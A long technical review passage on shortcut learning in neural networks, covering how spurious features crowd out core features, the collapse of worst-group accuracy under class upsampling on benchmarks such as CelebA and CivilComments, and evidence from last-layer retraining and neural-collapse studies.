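The shortcut weight then grows exponentially. Each step increases it by an amount proportional to the learning rate times the sum of its current size and the scale of the starting weights. The core weights can grow by a similar percentage, but the added term that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about √d, or 100 with 10,000 inputs, ignoring powers of log d. This term is larger for the shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label by itself, whereas a unit starts to learn the XOR pattern only to the extent that its starting weights already respond to the right combination of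 the first two inputs. By the end of this phase, the network predicts nearly every example from the shortcut.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, proved that a shortcut can similarly take over early in training in a small convolutional network. The core feature in their model is no more complicated than the shortcut, but it is weaker. The network cubes its responses, so a small advantage grows rapidly. By their estimate, the shortcut takes over if the cube of the core feature's strength is below (1 − 2p) times the cube of the shortcut's strength. At p = 0.05, a shortcut about 4% stronger than the core feature would be enough. Their theorem covers training only until the network has learned the shortcut.

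### How the shortcut grows and holds the core feature back

The longest phase of the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed begins after this takeover. Because the network now depends almost entirely on the shortcut, the majority examples have a margin of about γ and the minority examples a margin of about −γ. The quantity γ is proportional to the square of the shortcut weight. At each step, the shortcut weight w changes by approximately

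η w (1 − p − ψ(γ))

where η is the learning rate and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ)).

The bracket is the difference between two pushes. Under the logistic loss, an example with margin m pushes on the weights with a force proportional to ψ(−m), which is near 0 for a confident correct answer and near 1 for a confident mistake. The majority makes up 1 − p of the data, and each of its examples pushes the shortcut up with force ψ(−γ) = 1 − ψ(γ). The minority makes up p of the data and pushes it down with force ψ(γ). The net push is

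(1 − p)(1 − ψ(γ)) − pψ(γ) = 1 − p − ψ(γ)

For p = 0.1, this equals 0.40 when γ is 0, 0.17 when γ is 1 and 0.02 when γ is 2. At γ = 3 it is −0.05, so the shortcut would shrink. The balance point is γ = ln((1 − p)/p), which is 2.20 for p = 0.1 and 4.60 for p = 0.01. This is the log-odds that the shortcut is right, so in a network that uses only the shortcut, γ grows until the network's confidence matches the shortcut's accuracy.

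Both groups push the core weights in the right direction, but only weakly. Most majority examples are already classified correctly by a wide margin, so their gradient has shrunk to about exp(−γ). The minority examples are badly misclassified and have nearly full gradients, but they make up only a fraction p of the data. The total push is therefore roughly exp(−γ) + p. As the shortcut grows, the majority's part shrinks exponentially, and if p is tiny, the minority's part is too small to compensate, so the shortcut suppresses the core feature.

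The theorem applies when p is much smaller than 1/log d. Over the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, γ rises to about log log d. At that point exp(−γ) is about 1/log d, and the net push on the shortcut is approximately 1/log d − p. If p is far below 1/log d, the push stays positive and the shortcut keeps growing throughout the run. The threshold 1/log d falls slowly as the number of inputs increases, from about 0.14 for 1,000 inputs to 0.07 for a million. Because p must be much smaller than this, the theorem describes a limit in which the minority share goes to zero.

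Under these conditions, they proved that as d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. Up to a slowly growing factor, the network trains for the number of steps that Glasgow found sufficient to learn the XOR label without a shortcut. So the shortcut prevents the network from learning a core feature it would otherwise have learned.

The guarantee does not extend to arbitrarily long training. For any fixed p above zero, the growth equation has a balance point that the shortcut must eventually approach. The theorem shows that the shortcut can keep growing long after it dominates the network's predictions, but it does not establish whether the core feature would emerge in a run ten or a hundred times as long.

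### What happens when exceptions are less rare

For larger values of p, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation but no theorem. Their main simulations used 100 inputs, ten hidden units and 5,000 new examples per step. With a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights grew exponentially at first and then shrank. Several units began to learn the core feature around step 500. In a network with 50 hidden units, both groups eventually reached perfect accuracy.

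The shortcut remained. The units split into those that responded mainly to the core feature and those that responded mainly to the shortcut, and the core group was larger when p was larger. The split and the surviving shortcut match what Qiu and colleagues had found in other trained networks.

LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the shortcut overshoots its balance point and shrinks, which weakens the suppression and lets the core feature start to grow. The order is somewhat different in their simplified calculation, which follows a single unit in continuous time. Without the core feature, the shortcut moves steadily to its balance point and stays there. The shortcut drops below that point only once the core feature has started to grow.

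The simplified equations also indicate how far the shortcut's contribution to the margin could drop. Once the core feature is strong enough to make both groups' margins large, the logistic loss behaves like the exponential loss. The pushes on the shortcut then balance when its contribution is ½ ln((1 − p)/p), the same value as in the two-input linear classifier. At p = 0.1, the contribution would fall from 2.20 towards 1.10, so the shortcut would weaken but not disappear, as in the simulations.

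The calculation also gives a formula for the time at which the core weight overtakes the shortcut weight. Suppose the shortcut starts at its balance point, where its weight is the square root of γ* = ln((1 − p)/p). The core weight starts at a small value w₀ and grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2p(1 − p)γ*

It catches up after a time of

τ = ln(√γ*/w₀) / R

where time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With w₀ = 0.01, the formula gives these values:

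| Minority share p | Shortcut weight √γ* | Core growth rate R | Crossing time τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 0.396 | 12.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.280 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.14 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 2.63 | 0.014 | 404 |

At the learning rate of 0.05 used in the main simulations, the crossing takes about 250 steps for p = 0.1 and 1,180 for p = 0.01. Rarer exceptions delay the crossing so much mainly because they slow the growth of the core weight. The shortcut's higher balance point matters much less, since it appears only inside a logarithm. The starting value of the core weight also has a limited effect: at p = 0.01, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 lengthens the wait from 1,180 steps to about 2,200.

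These times are probably too short for a real network. The theorem's proof gives an upper limit on how fast the core weights can grow, and the simplified calculation uses a version of that limit as the actual speed. The calculation also ignores how the growing core weight affects the margins, which LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate would change the crossing time only by a constant. A network that starts from small weights instead of the balance point needs additional time for the shortcut to grow. The formula also follows one unit that holds both features, while in the simulations different units specialised in different features.

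The supply of new examples is probably the most important assumption. At the balance point, the majority and the minority each provide exactly half of the push on the core weight. The minority keeps providing its half because the network still gets new exceptions wrong. If the network instead memorised a fixed set of exceptions, as the linear classifier of Puli and colleagues did through its noise inputs, their push would fade. Nothing would then stop the shortcut from growing, and its growth would shrink the majority's half as well. This is an inference from LaBonte and Muthukumar's equations, not a result they proved, since they note that their methods do not cover repeated data. It suggests that the crossing could come much later, or never, when a network trains for many epochs on the same few exceptions.

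## Benchmarks on which the rarest group loses accuracy as training goes on

On the standard benchmarks, networks train for many epochs on a small, fixed set of exceptions, which sometimes makes them worse at classifying new ones. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tracked each group's accuracy during training and found that worst-group accuracy fell on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) describe the same fall on CelebA. This contradicts the assumption behind Just Train Twice that a network starts out poor on the worst group and then improves.

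The fall on CivilComments was probably large. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar's network finished training with a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. They cite 78.9% from earlier work that balanced the classes in the same way but stopped training early. Different researchers ran the two experiments, so the gap of almost 19 points is only a rough estimate of the fall.

The 2023 paper did not explain why accuracy fell for the rarest group. A year later, LaBonte and colleagues traced the fall to how the networks' training batches were balanced between classes.

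### Three ways to balance the classes

The CelebA training set has 138,503 faces that are not blond and 24,267 that are, a ratio of 5.71 to 1. The ratio is 3.31 to 1 in Waterbirds and 7.85 to 1 in CivilComments, while the classes in MultiNLI are already equal in size. A network trained on unequal classes tends to favour the common one, and there are three usual ways to correct this.

Before training begins, subsetting removes random examples from the larger class until both classes are the same size. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws examples of the rare class more often, so that each batch contains equal numbers of both classes on average. Upweighting draws examples at their natural rate and multiplies the loss on the rare class by the class ratio. On average, upsampling and upweighting give the same gradient.

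The group sizes determine how each method treats the 1,387 images of blond men in CelebA. The table assumes 20 epochs and batches of 32 images.

| Method | Different faces in training | Blond men's share of the total weight | Times each blond man appears | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 162,770 | 0.9% | 20 | 102,000 |
| Subsetting | 48,534 | 2.9% | 20 | 30,000 |
| Upsampling | 162,770 | 2.9% | 67 | 102,000 |
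| Upweighting | 162,770 | 2.9% | 20, with 5.71 times the loss | 102,000 |

None of these methods uses group labels, so they boost blond women as much as blond men. Gender therefore remains a useful shortcut. The odds that a woman in the training data is blond are about 15 times the odds for a man, before and after balancing.

### The collapse

LaBonte and colleagues compared the three methods with unbalanced training. For Waterbirds and CelebA they used ConvNeXt-V2 Base, a convolutional image network with 88 million weights, and for CivilComments they used BERT Base, a language model with 109 million. Both models had been pretrained on other data. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and trained without early stopping until the training loss was about 0.0001 on Waterbirds and 0.001 on the other two datasets.

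On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both upsampling and upweighting. According to the conference poster by LaBonte and colleagues, both methods ended no better than unbalanced training. Worst-group accuracy did not collapse on Waterbirds, which has the mildest class imbalance, and upsampling finished there at 79.9%. On CelebA, it also collapsed with two other families of image networks.

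Average accuracy barely changes when accuracy on the rarest group falls. The CelebA test set contains only 180 blond men among 19,962 faces, so a drop of 30 percentage points in accuracy on them lowers the average by less than 0.3 points. Worst-group accuracy is also imprecise because the group is so small. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from having only 180 test faces is almost 4 points, and repeating the run with new seeds does not reduce it.

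The CelebA networks in the 2023 experiments had not fallen as far. Upsampling finished at 66.3% and unbalanced training at 44.1%, so balancing still helped at the end of the run. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the deeper fall in 2024 to training for about three times as many steps. But both studies ran for 20 epochs on CelebA, so each blond man appeared equally often in both, and the extra steps came from cutting the batch size from 100 to 32. The main network and the optimiser had also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of longer training.

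### Why removing data hurts on Waterbirds but not on CelebA

Subsetting avoided the collapse. It had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods on CelebA, 74.1%, but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the difference to where the small groups are.

Blond men, the only small group in CelebA, belong to the rare class, so subsetting keeps all of them and more than triples their share of the data. Subsetting leaves about 11,700 men and 12,600 women who are not blond.

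Waterbirds has a second small group inside its common class, the 184 landbirds on water. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves about 56 of these images. The minority share p stays at 0.05 because the cut removes landbirds on land at the same rate, but the network has far fewer examples of landbirds on water to learn from.

Extra examples of a common class often add little, so discarding 70% of CelebA may be less wasteful than it seems. In experiments reported in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022), adding only minority-class examples raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 percentage points, while adding only majority-class examples brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered accuracy.

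### The mixture method

LaBonte and colleagues also combined the two approaches. Their mixture method removes examples from the common class until the imbalance reaches a chosen, milder ratio, then upsamples the rare class to balance the classes in each batch. The method is the same as subsetting if the chosen ratio is 1 to 1, and the same as upsampling if the original ratio is kept.

On Waterbirds, a 2 to 1 ratio of landbirds to waterbirds keeps about 111 landbirds on water, compared with 56 under subsetting. The network is trained on each waterbird twice as often as each landbird, compared with 3.31 times as often under upsampling. Worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, slightly above the 79.9% of upsampling. A ratio of 3 to 1 worked best on CivilComments, at 77.6%. On CelebA, the mixture made the collapse less severe but did not beat subsetting. On all three benchmarks, choosing the ratio by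 worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, gave the same result as choosing it by worst-group accuracy.

These results fit the idea that heavy repetition causes the accuracy loss, but they don't establish it. LaBonte and colleagues list one number of epochs for each benchmark. If they used that number for every method, subsetting on CelebA involved less than a third as many training steps as upsampling, and the mixture fell in between. Shorter training could therefore explain some of the apparent stability. A fairer test would compare the methods after equal numbers of steps.

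Making the batches 2 to 1 without removing any data did worse than the mixture. But this version leaves the classes unequal, so the comparison does not separate the effect of repetition from that of balance.

### An earlier sighting, and what tuning changes

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a similar decline. On the real benchmarks, upsampled networks peaked early and then got worse, whether the upsampling balanced the classes or the groups. Subsetting the groups was more stable over long runs. LaBonte and colleagues describe the earlier finding as limited to a synthetic dataset with a linear classifier, which overlooks these benchmark results.

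They still got good final results by tuning. They ran 50 combinations of settings five times each for every method and benchmark, and chose the settings and the checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The table compares their tuned results with the untuned results that LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar recorded at the end of training, both with ResNet-50.

| Class balancing | CelebA, untuned | CelebA, tuned | Waterbirds, untuned | Waterbirds, tuned |
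|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 79.7% | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| Upsampling | 66.3% | 82.9% | 72.6% | 86.1% |

Tuning mattered much more than balancing. On CelebA, tuned subsetting reached 79.9%, about the same as tuned training with no balancing. The large differences between methods in the untuned experiments therefore depend on the settings. Tuning this way requires group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy with class upsampling was 13.1 points lower across the four benchmarks.

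They also measured how much worst-group accuracy fell when they gave up both early stopping and strong weight decay. It fell by 6.5 points with class upsampling, 12 with group upsampling and only 1.5 with group subsetting. But it also fell by 9.4 points with no balancing, so long training with little regularisation can lower accuracy even without upsampling. These figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the effect on CelebA could be much larger.

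The two teams disagree about class subsetting. Idrissi and colleagues advise against it, mainly because it reached 51.2% on CivilComments, while unbalanced training reached 61.3%. They suggest that the random cut may remove too many examples of the worst group. That is plausible for Waterbirds but cannot apply to the blond men in CelebA, since subsetting never removes them. On CivilComments, the disagreement may be partly due to the teams dividing the data into different groups, since Idrissi and colleagues mention the merged identity feature only when they describe training one of their methods.

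### Why the effect of repetition can wear off

Idrissi and colleagues explain the difference between upsampling and subsetting by noting that repeating examples does not change a linear classifier's maximum-margin solution. Upsampling therefore affects the course of training but not the solution the classifier converges to, unless something like weight decay keeps it from getting there. Subsetting can change that solution because it removes examples.

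Their synthetic experiment fits this account. Each example had a core feature, a shortcut four times as strong, and 1,200 noise inputs. The shortcut's correlation with the label was 0.8, which corresponds to p = 0.1 when the classes are equal. Under standard training, the classifier relied on the shortcut and used the noise inputs to memorise the minority examples, as in the model of Puli and colleagues. When the groups were subsetted, it relied on the core feature instead. Upsampling the groups worked too, but only with careful early stopping.

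The CelebA results look similar. Upsampling eventually does no better than unbalanced training, which can itself improve over time, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues. The two kinds of run may be approaching similar solutions from opposite directions. However, the maximum-margin argument covers only linear classifiers, and a deep network changes its features as it trains.

### A stronger shortcut or memorised examples?

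LaBonte and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small group within the rare class, and networks certainly do memorise some examples. Idrissi and colleagues found networks that classified every training example in the worst group correctly but still made many errors on new examples from that group. It is less clear whether the networks also come to rely more on the shortcut.

The best evidence about what triggers the collapse comes from balancing groups instead of classes. When blond and non-blond men and women are all equally common, gender no longer predicts hair colour. If the collapse happened only because gender remained useful in class-balanced batches, balancing the groups should prevent it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports that worst-group accuracy still fell dramatically on CelebA and CivilComments with both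 group upsampling and group upweighting, which points to memorisation as the trigger.

Memorisation could then bring the shortcut back. Suppose the core feature contributes C to the output and the shortcut contributes S, as in the earlier linear classifier, and that memorised details add M to the margin of each minority training example. The margins on the training data are then C + S for the majority and C − S + M for the minority. If both groups have equal total weight and the loss is exponential, the net push on the shortcut is proportional to

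½ exp(−(C + S)) − ½ exp(−(C − S + M))

When M = 0, the push is zero at S = 0, so training does not lead the classifier to use the shortcut. Once M is positive, the minority's loss shrinks and the majority outweighs it, so S grows until it reaches M/2. This assumes that C and M change slowly compared with S, as they might if the shortcut is a strong input.

For C = 1 and M = 3, the shortcut settles at 1.5, and every training example has a margin of 2.5. Memorised details add nothing to the margin of a new minority example, so its margin is C − S = −0.5 and the classifier gets it wrong. In this model, memorising examples causes the network to rely more on the shortcut. The calculation shows that this can happen, but not that it happened on CelebA.

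The same quantities suggest what to measure at each checkpoint:

- Half the difference between the margins of new majority and new minority examples estimates S.
- Half their sum estimates C.
- The gap between the margins of training and new minority examples estimates M.

If M grew while S stayed steady, that would indicate memorisation alone. If S grew relative to C, the network would be relying more on the shortcut. Growth in S alone would not show this, because all margins tend to grow late in training. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar plotted accuracy by group, which cannot separate these cases because blond men become harder to classify whether C falls or S rises.

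Blond men may also differ from blond women in ways unrelated to the shortcut, such as having shorter hair. Pairs of images that differ only in the shortcut would give a cleaner estimate of S. These are easy to make for Waterbirds by pasting the same bird onto both backgrounds. To test memorisation directly, researchers could hold back some blond men at the start and use them to replace repeated faces during training. If repetition is the cause, the new faces should reduce the collapse even though blond men keep the same share of each batch.

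Small margins around training examples are another, more local sign of memorisation, because one would expect them if the decision boundary bends around individual examples. *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023) found that standard training left small margins around minority-class examples and that a more strongly regularised method widened them. However, the paper studied rare classes, not rare groups within classes.

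On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw a collapse with group upweighting but not with group upsampling. Upweighting shows each example only at its natural rate, so repetition alone may not explain the collapse. The two methods' updates match on average but differ at individual steps. The smallest MultiNLI group makes up 0.7% of the data, so most batches of 32 contain none of its members, and under upweighting a batch that does contain one can produce an unusually large update. Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting gives too much weight to noisy minority examples.

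CivilComments does not fit the shortcut explanation. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar identify its worst group as toxic comments that mention an identity. This is not the rarest group, since the training data contains 17,784 such comments and only 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity. Mentioning an identity also makes the toxic label more likely, so a network that relied more on the shortcut should do better on this group. If the same group was the worst throughout the later experiments, overfitting to toxic comments in general is a better explanation than a stronger shortcut.

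Another result from the same benchmark supports the memorisation explanation. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar refitted only the final layer of a network, using balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy reached 77.9% when they used comments held out from the network's training, but only 61.9%, hardly better than before, when they used comments it had already trained on. The network had already fitted its training comments, so they showed few of the errors it would make on new ones. Its earlier layers still contained enough information to classify many more of the worst group correctly.

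## Whether the shortcut sits in the features or in the final layer

A network that misclassifies the worst group may lack the features it needs, or it may compute them but give them too little weight in its final layer. Refitting only the final layer improved performance on CivilComments, which suggests the second explanation. The difference matters because refitting the final layer takes minutes, while repairing damaged features requires retraining the network.

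### Retraining only the final layer

The final layer of a network takes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers compute. Last-layer retraining keeps the features and replaces the weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a version that uses group labels:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
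2. Discard the final layer and freeze the rest.
3. From held-out data, draw a random set with equally many examples of every group, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
4. Pass these examples through the frozen layers and fit a logistic regression from the features to the labels, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random sets, and average the weights.

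The procedure needs little data. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced set contains at most 532 images.

The new layer is also a linear probe, so worst-group accuracy after retraining measures how decodable the core feature is.

### Core features in networks that fail

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on three versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often a bird appeared on its usual background. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images with the background replaced by plain grey.

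| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds reached 95.5% accuracy on such images. The network trained without exceptions recognised the birds in them almost as well. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the output for a full picture was close to the sum of the outputs for the bird and for the background. This gives some support to the toy calculations that treat the core feature and the shortcut as separate terms in a sum.

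However, these networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and much of their ability to recognise birds came from that pretraining. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted a new final layer to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on Waterbirds before its final layer was retrained. Waterbirds is therefore a weak test of whether a network can learn good features from biased data.

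A better test starts from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-20, on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom image determined the label, and the digit was the shortcut. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network scored 0% on the worst group. Yet a logistic regression on its features could accurately distinguish 7s from 9s and coats from dresses in the bottom half, though not cars from trucks, perhaps because they are much harder to learn than the digits. When the minority share p was 0.01 or 0.05, retraining the final layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three tasks.

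This qualifies the extreme crowding out that Shah and colleagues reported, since they measured how much the network relied on features, not whether those features could be decoded. Blanking out the shortcut digit can also mislead. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a black top half looks more like a 1, and the network may still be using the shortcut after the digit is gone.

### Early stopping, before and after retraining

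To see whether long training damages the features, Izmailov and colleagues compared the last checkpoint of a run with the one that had the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They did this for class upsampling and group upsampling, which the paper calls reweighting, and for group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Besides the familiar benchmarks, they used satellite images in which the label is the type of building or land use and the groups are regions of the world.

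The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Method | Original network, end of run | Original network, stopped early | Retrained, end of run | Retrained, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Class upsampling | 65.4 | 74.5 | 90.4 | 89.1 |
| Waterbirds | Group upsampling | 67.7 | 77.4 | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 68.5 | 90.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Class upsampling | 46.1 | 76.8 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
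| CelebA | Group upsampling | 49.1 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 89.8 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 66.3 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 91.1 |
| CivilComments | Class upsampling | 63.4 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| CivilComments | Group upsampling | 73.5 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 77.0 |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 70.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 70.1 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 73.3 |
| Satellite images | Group DRO | 30.2 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 42.5 |

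With class upsampling on CelebA, early stopping improved the original network by 30.7 percentage points, but by only 1.3 points after retraining. Most of the other differences also shrank to 3 points or less. The clearest exception is group upsampling on CelebA, where the features from the end of the run were 4.4 points worse. The three runs of each kind varied much less than that, so long training seems to have damaged the features somewhat in this case.

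The direction of the small remaining differences depends on the dataset. The early features were better for all three methods on CelebA but worse for all three on CivilComments, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, even though early stopping had helped all the original networks. Longer training on CivilComments seems to have improved the features slightly while making the classifier worse.

With standard training, the features nearly stopped improving within five epochs on every dataset. Training for up to 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 20 on CelebA changed them little, even where the original network's worst-group accuracy fell. Retraining the final layer at the end of these runs raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1% on Waterbirds, from 44.0% to 89.4% on CelebA, from 61.0% to 78.8% on CivilComments and from 67.5% to 72.6% on MultiNLI. With group DRO on Waterbirds, accuracy after retraining did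 decline as training continued, but less than the original network's accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that networks may give spurious features more weight late in training while keeping the information about the core features. The evidence that networks keep this information is much stronger than the evidence that the weight shifts. Retraining the final layer uses new training examples, balances the groups and adds a penalty on the weights, all at once. It would also improve a final layer that had adapted to memorised examples, even if the weight on the shortcut had never changed.

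Retraining the final layer can fix a problem that started in earlier layers. For example, if earlier layers doubled the activation of the background feature, its contribution to the output would double even if the final layer stayed the same. Retraining could cancel this by halving the feature's weight. To find out where a shortcut grew, researchers would have to compare activations and weights at several checkpoints.

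Izmailov and colleagues measured how well a classifier could predict the shortcut from the features before and after training on each dataset. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict in many of the networks. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, there was no consistent trend. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy at detecting a negation word rose from 69.9% to 83.6% in BERT Base, but only from 66.4% to 68.3% in DeBERTa Large, a stronger language model. Training therefore does not always make a shortcut easier to decode, but these comparisons cover whole training runs, so they can't isolate the effect of late training.

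### Separate neurons for the shortcut and the core feature

Retraining can work only if the final layer can reduce the shortcut's influence without losing the core feature. Qiu and colleagues examined individual neurons to see why this is possible. In their networks with 100 hidden neurons, trained on strings of +1s and −1s, some neurons developed large weights on the shortcut's entries early on and kept them. Most of the neurons that later learned the core feature had not taken part in this early growth. The same division appeared in a four-layer network, where core neurons in one layer drew mainly on core neurons in the layer below.

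Their theory suggests why neurons that learn the shortcut rarely switch to the core feature. If a ReLU neuron's weights on the shortcut's entries are large enough, the core entries can no longer change whether it activates. In a simplified model of late training, the gradient on its core weights is then exactly zero. The neuron keeps responding to the shortcut, and a small network might not have enough other neurons to learn the core feature.

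Retraining sharply reduced the weight of the shortcut neurons. In the task where both features are products of entries, core neurons had an average final-layer weight 1.58 times that of shortcut neurons. After retraining on data with the original correlation (p = 0.1), the ratio was 3.56. After retraining on balanced data it was 57, because the average shortcut weight had dropped from 0.97 to 0.01. On a second task, in which the features can be learned one step at a time, the ratio rose from 1.79 to 2.13 with the original correlation and to 17 with balanced data.

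For image networks, Qiu and colleagues fitted one final layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the shortcut, then counted the neurons with substantial weights in each. They report decodability as a correlation, which the table converts to average accuracy over balanced groups. The "Dominoes" images are stacked pairs like those of Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Dataset | Core neurons | Shortcut neurons | Neurons in both sets | Core feature decoded | Shortcut decoded |
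|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 | 90.2% | 100% |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 | 90.7% | 78.9% |

Ignoring the shared neurons lowered these accuracies by less than 3 points. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the two features may occupy separate parts of the network, at least in the last layer.

The small overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. Two random sets of 135 and 72 neurons from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50 would share about five on average, and the sets in the Waterbirds network shared six. The penalty on the weights also favours small sets. The counts show that a final layer can use mostly different neurons for the two features, which is enough for retraining to help, but the core neurons may still carry information about the background.

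Harder tasks provide the best evidence that a shortcut can damage the features themselves. Qiu and colleagues built a version of Dominoes in which the core feature is cat or dog and the shortcut is truck or car, with p = 0.05. Accuracy on balanced data was 85% after training without the correlation and 69% after training with it. Retraining the final layer on balanced data raised the lower figure to only about 78%. On a hard task with 60,000 strings, the three accuracies were 88%, 78% and 81%. Retraining therefore recovered roughly half of the loss in the first case and a third in the second. The rest may remain because the shortcut affected what the earlier layers learned from a limited dataset.

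### Neural collapse as a possible cause

Neural collapse might explain why the final layer comes to favour the shortcut late in training. It has four parts, which appear together when a network trains on balanced data long after its training error has reached zero:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge to their average.
- The class averages spread out until the angles between them are equal and as large as possible.
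- The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's prediction reduces to choosing the class whose average is nearest.

This might strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a network represents the bird as +1 or −1 and the background as +b or −b. In the Waterbirds training set, where p is 0.05, the waterbird average is roughly (1, 0.9b) and the landbird average is (−1, −0.9b). A new waterbird on land has the features (1, −b). Choosing the nearest average classifies it correctly only if 1 − 0.9b² is positive, so a background signal slightly stronger than the bird signal (b above about 1.05) would be enough to misclassify the minority.

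Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, tracked collapse on a biased version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Most images in each class shared a misleading visual attribute, and p was 0.05. In the first 60 of 500 training epochs, accuracy on the majority rose quickly, and measures of the first three parts of collapse fell steeply towards zero. Later training fitted the minority examples and eventually brought the loss to zero, but test accuracy on the minority stayed low and the measures stopped falling. On ordinary CIFAR-10, all three measures went to zero.

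Wang and colleagues conclude that the network organises its features around the shortcut early and cannot easily rearrange them later, when only a few examples require it. To reduce the pressure on the network to learn the shortcut itself, they gave the final layer a shortcut signal during training and removed it at test time. Minority accuracy improved and the features collapsed more fully, whereas the biased network had failed to collapse. Complete collapse therefore went with better generalisation in their experiments. This does not fit the idea that collapse causes the bias, although the early, partial convergence around the shortcut might cause it.

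### A test on the four benchmarks

Hill and colleagues began with the hypothesis that collapse explains both the bias and the success of retraining. The training features would collapse to class averages dominated by the majority, which would bias the final layer. The features of held-out examples would not collapse, so a new layer fitted to them would move towards the maximum-margin solution, which might ignore the shortcut.

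One study measured the ratio of feature spread within classes to spread between classes on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The ratio should approach zero if the features collapse. It fell in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. At the end it was within a factor of ten of the ratio on held-out data. A transformer trained on the two image benchmarks behaved the same way.

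The measurement could miss a collapse. Hill and colleagues used 100,352 numbers per image for ResNet-50, or 2,048 channels at each of 49 positions. A standard ResNet-50 averages each channel over these positions before the final layer. Birds in different parts of the picture would therefore keep the measured spread high even if the averaged features had nearly converged. Measuring the 2,048 averages would be a more direct test.

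The proposed explanation of retraining is unlikely to be right, even if the features do collapse. The new final layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on held-out data was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy, with correlations from about −0.14 to 0.53.

### Group balance and new examples

Hill and colleagues found a simpler explanation by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for retraining. They kept the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it lowered accuracy when they were less balanced. The results after retraining closely followed those of networks trained from the start at the same ratio. The two sets of results had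 an average correlation of 0.997 on CivilComments and 0.93 on Waterbirds, but only about 0.8 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA.

The two-input linear classifier predicts a similar pattern. Its shortcut weight levels off at half the logarithm of the ratio of majority to minority examples, which is 1.50 at 20 to 1, 0.80 at 5 to 1 and zero when the groups are equal. If a network already has both features, using the shortcut lowers the training loss when a new layer is fitted to data with the old mix, but not when it is fitted to balanced data.

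Balancing the groups equally is not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the held-out data approached equal balance, and standard training on all the data beat every retrained version.

Hill and colleagues use group balance to explain two methods that had seemed to work without it. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar had reported that retraining could help greatly even when the held-out data contained few examples from the worst group. But on CelebA and CivilComments, they had trained their networks with class upsampling, which had already lowered worst-group accuracy and left more room for retraining to improve it. On Waterbirds, they retrained on validation images, which are better balanced than the training images.

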